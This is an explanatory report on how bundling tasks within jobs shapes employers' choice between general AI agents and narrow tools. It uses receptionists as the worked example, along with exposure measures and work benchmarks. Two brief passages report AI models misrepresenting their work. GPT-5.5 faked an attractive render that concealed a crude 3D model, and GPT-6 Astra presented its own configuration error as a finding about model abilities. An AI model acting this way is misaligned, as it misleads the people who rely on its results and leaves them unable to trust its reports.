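# How the bundling of tasks within jobs affects the choice between general AI agents and narrow tools

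## Jobs as bundles of tasks and the argument for general agents

Most jobs consist of many different tasks that one person does for one wage. A receptionist at a medical clinic answers the telephone, books appointments, greets visitors, files records, and does many other things that aren't in the job description. Economists describe such a job as a bundle of tasks. How hard the tasks are to separate affects whether an employer will want several narrow AI tools that each do one thing or a general agent that can handle whatever comes up. It also matters for safety, because one proposal for keeping AI safe is to deliberately limit what each system can do or access, and an employer who needs the whole bundle done has a reason to prefer a system without such limits.

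### One job and its tasks

In O*NET OnLine, the United States' public database of occupations, the entry *Medical Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* covers medical and front-desk receptionists. It lists fifteen tasks, each with a score for importance. Answering the telephone and directing calls scores highest, at 91. Scheduling appointments and completing insurance forms score 88 each, greeting visitors 87, bookkeeping 80, and ordering supplies and similar clerical work 65.

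The rest of the job has to be observed directly. For *Bugbears in the Waiting Room*, Pope, Driessen and colleagues (2025) spent four to eight weeks in each of eight English general practices (family doctors' offices). Besides booking appointments, the receptionists there prepared biological samples for collection, produced letters, chased forms and dealt with prescription requests. In one call about a possible bite, the receptionist asked how long the problem had lasted and whether the patient had tried a pharmacist, sent a link for uploading a photograph, and put the patient on a list for a clinician to call back. All of this would appear on a task list as "schedule appointment". Receptionists also did things that a job description would probably not include. When the day's slots had gone, they tapped at the keyboard and sighed at the screen along with the patient, which made the patient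 less likely to turn on them.

Some of the unlisted work is clinical. Ban, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist*, reviewed 29 British studies and found that receptionists decided which patients most needed to be seen, handled repeat prescriptions and passed on blood test results. In 2024, surgeries were still advertising the job as office work for someone with people skills. Written procedures may also describe the work badly. *Protocol for using mixed methods and process improvement methodologies* reports that receptionists use tacit knowledge in repeat prescribing to bridge the gap between the formal routine and what actually happens. O*NET OnLine does capture traces of this unlisted work. In its survey of the occupation, 43% of respondents reported dealing with unpleasant, angry or discourteous people every day,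 but its fifteen listed tasks do not include how receptionists handle them.

In this report, a task is a unit of work with its own output, such as a booked appointment or a typed letter. An occupation is a category of similar work, such as medical secretary, while a job is one worker's position at one employer. The bundle is the set of tasks that the employer pays the worker to do. A side task is a task in the bundle that someone must do, even though it takes little time or appears in no job description. Side tasks can matter a great deal, as the blood test results show. Residual work is the set of tasks left to people after a machine takes over part of the job.

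Some surgeries in South Yorkshire now use an AI system called Emma to answer the telephone, but it still leaves some work for the reception desk. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the local patients' watchdog, Healthwatch Doncaster, found that Emma suits some patients very well and has made things worse for others. Patients who struggle with Emma can ask to go on a list so that their calls always reach a person, though hardly anyone knows the list exists. In nearby Rotherham, some callers whom Emma could not understand gave up and travelled to the surgery, so the front desk had to deal with their requests anyway, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, replies that more than 90% of patients report an improvement and that callers can ask for a member of staff at any time. That may well be right,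 but surgeries still need staff to take those calls.

### Generality, autonomy and permissions

People who describe AI as "powerful" or "agentic" often conflate three properties that an employer can buy separately. Generality is the number of kinds of task a system can do. Autonomy is how long it acts without a person checking it. Permissions determine which accounts, records, tools and machines it can access.

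Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate four systems from 0 to 5 on scales similar to these. Their closest equivalent to permissions is efficacy, which combines how much a system can change in its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. A system confined to a simulation scores low, one that acts only through people scores higher, and one that moves physical objects scores higher still.

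| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two language models are old and the scores are judgements, but the pattern does not depend on exact scores. The car drives itself through traffic but can do almost nothing else. The chatbot can translate, advise and write code, but it needs a person to start each exchange and act on the answer. AlphaGo chooses its own moves but cannot affect anything beyond the board.

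Permissions can also change while the underlying model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that one model's profile may vary hugely with the tools and environment around it, and contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes them. AI receptionists differ in a similar way. The one in Mobile News' *BT launches AI receptionist for businesses on any UK network* answers calls, books appointments and connects to Outlook and Google Calendar. Another, in Telecompaper's *Wavenet launches new AI Receptionist for GP practices*, asks patients triage questions and puts the answers into the surgery's workflow for staff to review, which keeps its autonomy low. A surgery could also install a very general model and let it see only the calendar.

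So "narrow" is ambiguous. Scoped AI, meaning AI limited on purpose, may lack the ability to do other tasks, or it may have the ability but lack the access. Commercial pressure could affect these two kinds of limit quite differently.

### The argument

The case that bundling favours general agents runs as follows.

1. Jobs contain many varied tasks, including side tasks that are irregular and poorly recorded.
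2. An employer gains disproportionately from automating the last of them.
3. The side tasks that remain cannot be cheaply handed to someone else.
4. One general system covers those tasks more cheaply than many narrow tools do.

Conclusion: competition pushes the firms that deploy AI toward general agents.

Further conclusion: keeping AI narrow for the sake of safety carries a commercial cost, and the cost grows as general agents improve.

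One familiar version of the idea is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that takes over a position much as a new hire would. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, says employers might want one because it would do many tasks for less money, work around the clock, and require neither healthcare nor payroll taxes. Several of those savings depend on replacing the whole position. An employer who automates four-fifths of a receptionist's work but keeps the receptionist on full time still pays for the health insurance. This is the intuition behind premise 2, where "disproportionately" means by more than the last task's share of the working day. Quality offers another reason to accept the premise, since one badly done task can spoil the value of all the others (economists call this O-ring production).

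Premise 1 seems to hold for receptionists. Finding out how far it holds across the economy, and how much of the typical bundle AI can already do, requires measurement. Premise 3 concerns what economists call unbundling cost, the loss when tasks that one worker used to do are split between workers or between a worker and a machine. The bitten patient's call shows where such a cost might come from. Whoever judges its urgency needs to know what the caller has just said, which slots are still free and which clinician is in the building, and the person answering the telephone has all of this information.

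Premise 4 is the easiest to take for granted. A general system can by definition cover more tasks, but whether it covers them more cheaply depends on prices, error rates and the labour of connecting software to a surgery's records. Automating one task also changes the return to automating the next, as EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* observes, so a firm may adopt a package of narrow tools at once. A surgery that did so would be responding to its bundle as premises 1 to 3 predict, without owning a general agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the link between generality and the replacement of labour "hypothesized".

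Many of the optimists Tawil describes expect jobs to keep a long tail of tasks that are difficult to automate, and expect this tail to sustain demand for human workers. In the argument above, the same long tail is the reason to buy a general agent. Both views can be right at different times, because these tasks protect workers' jobs until a system can do them, but also increase the reward for building such a system.

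The further conclusion assumes, in addition to the four premises, that safety requires limits on generality in particular. If limits on permissions provided most of the protection, a firm could buy a general agent and restrict its access, and the commercial cost would depend on how much access the side tasks require. A receptionist's side tasks require a lot, since prescriptions, test results and appointments are in different systems and samples are kept in a fridge. Replacing the receptionist also requires autonomy, because a system whose every output is reviewed by staff still needs the staff. An employer who wants the entire bundle done will therefore tend to want generality, broad access and autonomy together, even though they are separable in principle. One reason for wanting limits is the worry that general agents will behave unexpectedly in settings nobody planned for.

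### The economists' task model

The standard economic account of automation starts from tasks. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, trace it to Joseph Zeira's work in 1998 and to later papers by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo. A firm needs a fixed list of tasks to produce anything: welding the chassis is no substitute for installing the brakes, and a car without either is no car. Within each task, though, labour and machines are substitutes, often perfect ones, and the firm uses whichever is cheaper. If task $t$ takes $\ell_t$ hours of labour at wage $w$, or costs $m_t$ by machine, then a unit of output costs

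$$C=\sum_t \min(w\,\ell_t,\; m_t).$$

As AI improves or its price falls, $m_t$ drops below $w\,\ell_t$ for more tasks, and those tasks move from people to machines.

The tasks in this model are complements in output, since the firm has nothing to sell if it skips one, but what it pays for each task does not depend on who does the others. The firm can therefore always buy exactly the labour that the remaining tasks need. This leaves out premise 3 and, as a result, most of premise 2.

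The value of automating the last tasks in a job depends on whether the employer can buy labour for them separately. In an invented example, a surgery's receptionist works eight hours a day at £15 an hour, spending five hours on calls, two on records and one on everything else. Software can do the calls for £20 a day and the records for £5. In the task model, the surgery automates both and buys one hour of labour for the rest, so it pays £40 a day, down from £120. But if the remaining hour of work arrives in two-minute pieces between nine and five, someone has to be there all day. The surgery then pays £145, more than it did before buying the software, unless it finds other work to fill the gaps. A system that could also do the final hour's work, for £10 a day, would reduce the total to £35. That saves £5 a day in the task model and £110 if the surgery cannot buy the hour separately.

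Large employers can pool the leftover tasks. With eight such receptionists, the eight leftover hours might make one full-time job, which restores the £40 a head. Tawil gives a stylised example from retail, where four checkout kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers. The narrow machines save three of the four wages, even though nobody automates the last task. Pooling works when the leftover tasks can wait or when one person can watch several machines. It works less well for a surgery with one person at the desk.

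Several economists are now reworking the model to account for how jobs bundle tasks. In the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* (2026), Autor asks whether it is enough to treat AI as automating tasks or whether economics needs a richer notion of jobs. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026) that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks", and that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to break the bundle. Princeton's notes on a talk by Garicano list some things that can hold a bundle together: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that an employer can measure only jointly.

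Any of these could change. Employers choose where one job ends and the next begins, and *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that AI that only reduces the loss of context between workers can lead a firm to redraw its jobs without automating anything. For example, an AI system that kept good notes on every caller might make it cheaper to split the receptionist's work between two people, which would weaken premise 3.

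Tasks can also depend on each other when AI does them. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat production as a sequence of steps and find that comparative advantage can fail to predict who does each step when AI does several adjacent ones. A firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, because AI already does the steps on either side.

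## How much of an occupation AI can do, by task and by whole project

There are two main ways to estimate how much of a job AI can do. One is to judge, for each task in an occupation, whether AI could do it or whether people already use AI for it. The other is to give an AI system a complete piece of paid work and ask whether a client would accept the result. Task lists usually give much higher figures than whole projects, because AI can help a lot with a task without being able to finish the work on its own. Both kinds of evidence bear on premise 1, that jobs contain many varied and often poorly recorded tasks.

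### From task lists to exposure scores

Most task-based estimates start from O*NET, which lists the tasks in around 800 occupations. Each task has an importance score and a frequency rating, which comes from surveys of workers and ranges from yearly or less to hourly or more. O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so anyone who wants to know how a worker's time divides between them has to estimate it. For example, a receptionist might greet visitors and update records "several times daily", but spend ten minutes a day on one and three hours on the other.

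Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published a widely used set of task scores in 2023. In a March 2026 study of the labour market, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, explains how the scores work. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would take extra software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. If $\beta_i$ is the score of task $i$ and $s_i$ is its share of working time, the exposure of the occupation is

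$$E=\sum_i s_i\,\beta_i .$$

A cruder version gives every task the same weight. The example below shows how much the weights matter, using six of the tasks that O*NET lists for medical secretaries. The scores and hours are invented, and the example assumes that these tasks fill the whole day.

| Task | Score | Hours a day | Score × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering and directing calls | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
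| Scheduling appointments | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Completing insurance forms | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Greeting visitors | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Bookkeeping | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordering supplies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3.5 | 8 | 3.25 |

Five of the six tasks (83%) have some exposure. The task scores total 3.5 out of 6, an average of 58%. Weighted by time, exposure is 3.25 hours out of 8, or 41%. These figures all describe the same job and technology, but the time-weighted one is much lower because the two tasks that a language model can speed up on its own take only an hour in total, while greeting visitors takes two and a half hours.

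A task scores 1 if AI would at least halve the time it takes, so even the 41% is not the share of the receptionist's labour that AI would save. The surgery saves at least half an hour a day on forms and bookkeeping with a language model alone, and at least two and three-quarter hours a day with all the extra software for calls, appointments and supplies. But a person may still have to do or supervise what remains of every task on the list. A job can therefore have high exposure even if AI takes over none of its tasks completely, which makes high exposure a poor guide to whether an employer could automate the whole bundle.

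### What people actually use AI for

Theoretical exposure is also much higher than actual use. Anthropic combined the 2023 scores with records of how people use Claude into a measure called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if it is theoretically feasible and appears often enough in work-related use. It gets full weight if Claude does it with little human involvement and half weight if a person works on it alongside Claude. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by time. For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. For office and administrative occupations, which include receptionists, theoretical exposure is 90%.

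The gap may exist because models don't do some of the tasks well enough, or because the law, missing software or the need for a person to check the output slows adoption for others. One of the tasks with a score of 1 is authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed this up but had not observed Claude doing it. Receptionists in English practices also deal with prescriptions, and a surgery might understandably hesitate to delegate them.

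The scores have some predictive value, since 97% of the tasks that appeared in the usage data had scores of 0.5 or 1. But both the 94% and the 33% are uncertain. The 94% reflects what language models could do in early 2023, so it may miss tasks that have become feasible since. The 33% counts only Claude use, so it misses people who do the same work with another company's model.

Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by data entry keyers at 67%, while 30% of workers were in occupations with no measurable coverage, such as cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. No occupation came close to complete coverage, which is consistent with premise 1. However, the measure would also come to 75% if Claude helped with every task in an occupation but people stayed closely involved in half of the work, so the remaining 25% for programmers may include tasks that AI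 helps with. In that case, the employer would still need the programmer, but to supervise the work rather than to do a separate set of leftover tasks.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude's use, offers a simpler measure. In data from January 2025, 36% of occupations in the sample used Claude for at least a quarter of their tasks. By the January 2026 report the figure was 49%. Some of that increase is an artefact of the method, because the later figure pools data from all the reports to date. A task that appeared in one sample stays in the total even if nobody uses Claude for it again, so the pooled share can hardly fall. Use is also concentrated in a few tasks. Of about 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai, the ten most common made up 24% of the November 2025 sample, up from 21% in January 2025.

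Counting a task as covered doesn't mean that AI does it well. Anthropic therefore introduced "effective coverage", which weights each task by Claude's success rate, by how often workers do the task and by how long it takes. In the invented surgery, suppose people use AI for appointments, insurance forms and bookkeeping, and that it succeeds 60%, 90% and 80% of the time. Three tasks out of six gives a task coverage of 50%. Effective coverage is

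$$\frac{(1\times0.6)+(0.5\times0.9)+(0.5\times0.8)}{8}=\frac{1.45}{8}\approx 18\%.$$

The figure is low because nobody in the example uses AI for the calls, which take three hours of the day. The adjustment can also raise coverage. If AI reliably does an occupation's one dominant task, effective coverage will be higher than the task list suggests, as Anthropic found for data entry keyers and radiologists. Teachers and software developers were less affected than their task coverage implied. According to the full version of Anthropic's report, Claude is proficient at large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Premise 1 is probably weakest in occupations like data entry, where one task fills most of the day.

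The success rates probably overstate how well AI could replace a worker. Anthropic estimates that Claude succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours when businesses connect to it through their own software, and on tasks of about 19 hours in the Claude.ai chat application. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on a fixed set of tasks, puts the equivalent figure for the same model at 2 hours. Anthropic attributes the difference to users breaking large tasks into steps, correcting Claude along the way, and choosing tasks they expect to work. An employer who replaced the worker would lose this help.

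Anthropic estimates that the tasks Claude covers require an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. Removing these tasks would therefore leave many jobs, including those of travel agents and technical writers, with a less skilled mix of work. The receptionist's remaining tasks fit this pattern and include greeting people and putting samples in a fridge. The implications for the argument about general agents are mixed. Less skilled tasks may be cheaper to hand to another worker, which would weaken premise 3, but many of them require someone to be in the room.

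### Physical side tasks

Language models can't do physical tasks such as carrying a sample to the fridge. For these, Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) adds an index of what current robots can do. The paper defines a robot as an autonomous machine that senses and acts in the physical world. Robots can perform about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, equivalent to 34% of all working hours. About 80% of task time is exposed to robots, language models or both. Most of the rest is highly interpersonal or requires physical skills that robots still lack.

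"Can perform" is generous, because robots can do most of these tasks only in limited settings. The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, explains that the index distinguishes places designed around robots, such as assembly lines, from fairly orderly places like warehouses and from unpredictable ones like public roads. A task counts towards the three-quarters even if a robot can do it only on an assembly line. Nursing and general repair still score low, because robots can do little of that work even under highly controlled conditions.

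Cost reduces the figure much further. Anthropic finds that robots are cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of job tasks, and that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, this will take 40 years to reach 10%. According to 최, prices have fallen about 3% a year, which would add up to a fall of roughly 70% over 40 years. A 20% fall, which would take about seven years at that rate, would raise the cost-competitive share to only 0.8% of working time. These forecasts assume that the trend continues, and a breakthrough in cheap general-purpose robots would make them wrong. Robots' abilities are also improving slowly. Each year they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't, which is now around half a percentage point of all physical work.

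Side tasks add to the cost of automating a job such as welding. A robot with a camera and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects finished work. 최 reports that automating these tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Robots can do 97% of packaging workers' tasks, and packaging is one of the few occupations where they compete on price.

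Something similar probably applies to the surgery on a smaller scale. A robot that could label samples, restock leaflets and help a patient with a walking frame would be busy for perhaps an hour a day, but the surgery would pay for it all day. Even if a general software agent covered every digital task, the surgery would still need a person on the premises for the physical ones. It can't yet make the large saving that would come from removing the whole position, so it can choose between one general system and several narrow tools on price and quality.

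The pressure towards general agents should therefore be strongest in jobs that people do entirely at a computer. Physical tasks take up 46% of all working time, according to 최, so jobs with some physical work must account for at least 46% of hours. That leaves at most 54% for jobs done entirely at a computer. The true figure is probably much lower, since most manual jobs include some paperwork and many desk jobs include some fetching and carrying. Some employers could give the physical tasks to a colleague who is already there, but that depends on how easily those tasks can be separated from the rest of the job.

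### What task lists leave out

All of these estimates are limited by what the task lists leave out. The most obvious omission is the share of time spent on each task, which researchers must estimate before they can weight the tasks. The lists also omit the order of tasks, which matters because AI may be more useful for a run of adjacent steps than for the same steps scattered through the day.

Unrecorded side tasks are harder to correct for. In the invented example, the six listed tasks filled all eight hours. Suppose instead that the receptionist spends an hour and a half calming upset patients, chasing missing letters and finding out which doctor has gone home, and that AI can do none of this. If the listed tasks shrink in proportion to make room, exposure falls from 41% to 33% of the day. A researcher working from the task list would still report 41%, because the list hasn't changed. AI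 might be good at some of the unlisted work, and chasing letters seems well within its abilities. But exposure scores don't measure how large the unrecorded part of a job is, so evidence for that half of premise 1 has to come from people who watch the work being done, as Pope and colleagues did in English surgeries.

The work also varies by employer. The O*NET entry describes medical secretaries across the United States, where completing insurance forms is among their most important tasks. A receptionist in an English practice funded by the National Health Service has few such forms to complete but may well prepare samples. Within one country, a receptionist in a large clinic may only answer the telephone, while one in a small practice does every task on the list and others besides. Averaging these jobs produces an occupation with many moderately important tasks, even if some workers spend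 the whole day on two. Premise 1 is about individual jobs, so this averaging could make it look stronger than it is.

In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users about how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their usage. They reported a higher share than the observed exposure of their occupations. Anthropic offers two possible explanations, that not everyone does every task in their occupation and that the survey mostly reaches heavier users of AI. The second is plausible because computer and mathematical workers made up roughly 30% of respondents but are only 4% of US employment.

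People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of tasks AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement, awareness of context and reasoning about the particular situation. Experienced workers were especially likely to add building trust and managing people. They might be defending their position, but the difference could also arise because workers collect side tasks over the years as they learn how things work. More than a third of all respondents nonetheless expected AI to be capable of most or nearly all of their tasks within 12 months.

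### Tests on whole projects

A project from a real client avoids some of these problems, since whoever does it has to complete every part, listed or not. The best-known test that uses such projects is the Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025 by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* consists of 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed. The researchers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers and removed those that were incomplete, impossible to reproduce or below professional quality. Each remaining project includes a written brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raise the means to 28.9 hours and $632.60. One of the 240 projects was to make a 3D model of a set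 of earbuds and five animations of the product's features, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Human graders are expensive, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows why the researchers still use them. The researchers built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. Current AI is weak at operating the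 software needed to do this, so an employer can't yet rely on another AI system to check the work with much confidence.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best system at launch completed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The best result had therefore risen from 6 to 38 of the 240 projects. Some early coverage gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and that the score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed the other 22. Fable 5.2 has since come out, so the best available system would probably score higher now.

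Not all of the improvement came from the models. The newer ones also had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until the draft passed or the budget ran out. The budget was $30 per project at launch, $50 for most of the July models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. An employer could reasonably provide all this, but it adds to the cost. A client who sent every project to Fable 5 could spend up to about $950 per acceptable result ($150 divided by 0.158), not counting the cost of checking which results were acceptable. The client would spend much less if they knew in advance which projects would succeed, so much of the commercial value of such systems may depend on being able to predict this.

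A project is itself a small bundle of tasks, so an agent can do most of it and still deliver something the client won't pay for. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete (a video was cut short, for example, or a file was missing), and 14.8% had parts that didn't match, as when a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. A project could fail in more than one way.

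The Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person needed to complete a project increased. Current models can do in minutes some digital art and coding work that takes a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe a piece of music or try out a real-time video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Small side tasks therefore aren't necessarily easy to automate. A receptionist's two-minute task could still require a person after AI can handle the three hours of calls.

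The index covers only some remote work. It leaves out projects that involve physical labour, long-term evaluation or direct contact with the client, and it leans towards visual and audio media. A receptionist's job would fail all but one of these conditions. Two other tests are closer to office work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a February 2026 report for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compares all three. The table uses the report's figures and adds the July score for the Remote Labor Index.

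| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Type of work | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Where the tasks come from | Real past projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
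| Grading | People compare AI and human work | People compare AI and human work | An AI model applies a checklist |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
| Top score, July 2026 | 15.8% | – | – |

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations whose work is largely digital, selected partly using O*NET from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation from a spreadsheet of prices. GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the human in 74% of tasks, with graders preferring its work in 60% and rating it as equal in another 14%.

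Mercor's APEX-Agents gives the system a folder full of duplicates, half-finished work and documents about other clients. The system has to find what it needs before it can, for example, decide whether a data breach involved personal data under European law. Brand and Burnham suspect that this makes APEX-Agents a better measure of how well AI works in an unfamiliar workplace. However, the experts also revised tasks to make them harder for models, which may have made the tasks less typical. Several newer generations of models have come out since February, so the scores for both tests are probably out of date.

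### Why a high score would not mean an automated profession

Brand and Burnham think the account manager's employer would still need the account manager even if a model scored 100% on GDPval. In all three tests, the system gets one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands in its output. Real clients change their minds, and much of the work is finding out what they want. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also provide exactly the information needed, whereas an office worker has to find it in several systems while doing other things. None of the tests includes the employer's wider policies and strategy, and the researchers have removed confidential and personal details from the files.

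These omissions look much like side tasks. Someone has to notice that a quotation is needed, find out which discount this customer got last year, and deal with the complaint when the equipment arrives late. When a test starts with a complete brief, a person has already done part of the job. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI reached very high scores, people would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking what AI produces. They compare this to the effect of coding agents on programmers. On this view, AI adds tasks to the bundle as well as removing them, since somebody has to delegate and check the work.

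Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own work, giving six models 11 of its tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools much as an employee would, and Epoch graded them by the standards it applies to staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

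One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why a partly correct result can be worth much less than 65% of a correct one. In a pilot experiment, it set the limit on the length of the tested models' responses too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion, even though most of the steps in the experiment were fine. To find the error, someone would have had to go back through the set-up, which takes up some of the time the AI saved.

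The one clear success was basic charts. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable one at the first attempt most of the time, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work. They expect other tasks to follow one at a time as models become good enough at each. This fits the economists' task model, and Epoch started saving time without waiting for a system that could do a whole job. Hong (2026) tested six newer models on Epoch's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and Epoch's staff may be stricter than most employers.

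ORGWorld is the most direct attempt to test AI agents on a bundle of tasks. It puts them through simulated nine-hour workdays in which they must handle changing responsibilities and follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (December 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models tested stayed below 20%. The best score is far higher than the first Remote Labor Index results would have suggested.

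A day is a short time, though, for an employer thinking of replacing someone. If Fable 5.2 had a 69.6% chance of success each day, independent of the other days, it would succeed on all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. How much the failures matter depends on what goes wrong and whether anyone is still there to fix it.

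## Why the last task matters most to an employer's costs

Premise 2, that an employer gains disproportionately from automating the last tasks in a bundle, is true for some employers and false for others, depending largely on how many people they employ.

### Pooling the leftover work

A doctor's surgery with one full-time receptionist saves no wages if software does 90% of the work but someone still has to be there all day for the rest. If the same software does 90% of the work of ten people in a call centre, the centre saves nine of the ten wages, provided it can send all the remaining calls to one person.

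The table extends this to employers of other sizes. It assumes that employers can pool all the leftover work but must employ a whole number of people, and it excludes the cost of the software.

| Workers before | Workers after automating 90% | Share of wages saved | Further share saved by automating the last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
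| 15 | 2 | 87% | 13% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% | 10% |

Automating the last tenth of the lone receptionist's work saves the entire wage, so premise 2 holds in its strongest form. In the call centre, it saves a tenth of the wages, in proportion to the work. Real call centres would fall somewhere in between, because several callers can have unusual problems at once. One person working at full capacity would keep some of them on hold for a long time, so the centre would probably keep a second person.

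Ford had plenty of work to pool in the early 1980s, when more than 500 people in North America worked on paying its suppliers. Yu (2026) explains in *Ford Got Automation Right in the 1980s* that clerks compared three documents for every purchase (the order, a slip from the loading dock and the supplier's invoice) and investigated when they disagreed. Ford planned to speed up the comparison with a computer and expected to cut labour costs by 20%, or about 100 people's wages, without automating any clerk's whole job. It then discovered that the equivalent department at Mazda had five people. Mazda was smaller than Ford, but not a hundred times smaller, so Ford may have had more to gain from changing how it paid bills than from automating every step of the existing process.

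The number of tasks in a job could matter too. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, considers a firm that would need to spend $10 million to automate one task. If that task is the whole job, the firm can replace the worker and keep the savings. If the job includes 19 other tasks, the firm still needs the worker. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers and warehouse workers, whose jobs consist of a few core tasks, than about management consultants. But this example assumes that the firm can't redistribute the other 19 tasks. If it had 200 such workers, each dividing their time equally between 20 tasks, it could automate one task, share out the rest and employ ten fewer people.

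### Amdahl's law and the cost of the last few per cent

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described a related limit in 1967. If a fraction $p$ of a job becomes $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

Amdahl's law was originally about computers, but it also applies to people's work. If AI does 90% of a lawyer's work instantly, the lawyer can handle ten times as many cases. If AI makes that 90% only ten times faster, perhaps because the lawyer has to check the results, the lawyer can handle about 5.3 times as many. Better AI can bring that figure closer to ten, but it can't exceed ten unless AI also takes on some of the remaining work. Automating 95% of the job raises the limit to 20, and automating 99% raises it to 100, so each additional percentage point raises the limit by more than the one before.

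The same limit may apply to whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links, the tasks left to people that limit output. The weak links may also fall further behind. In preliminary estimates for the United States, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If that continues, an employer who automates a task gets faster improvement in later years as well as the immediate saving.

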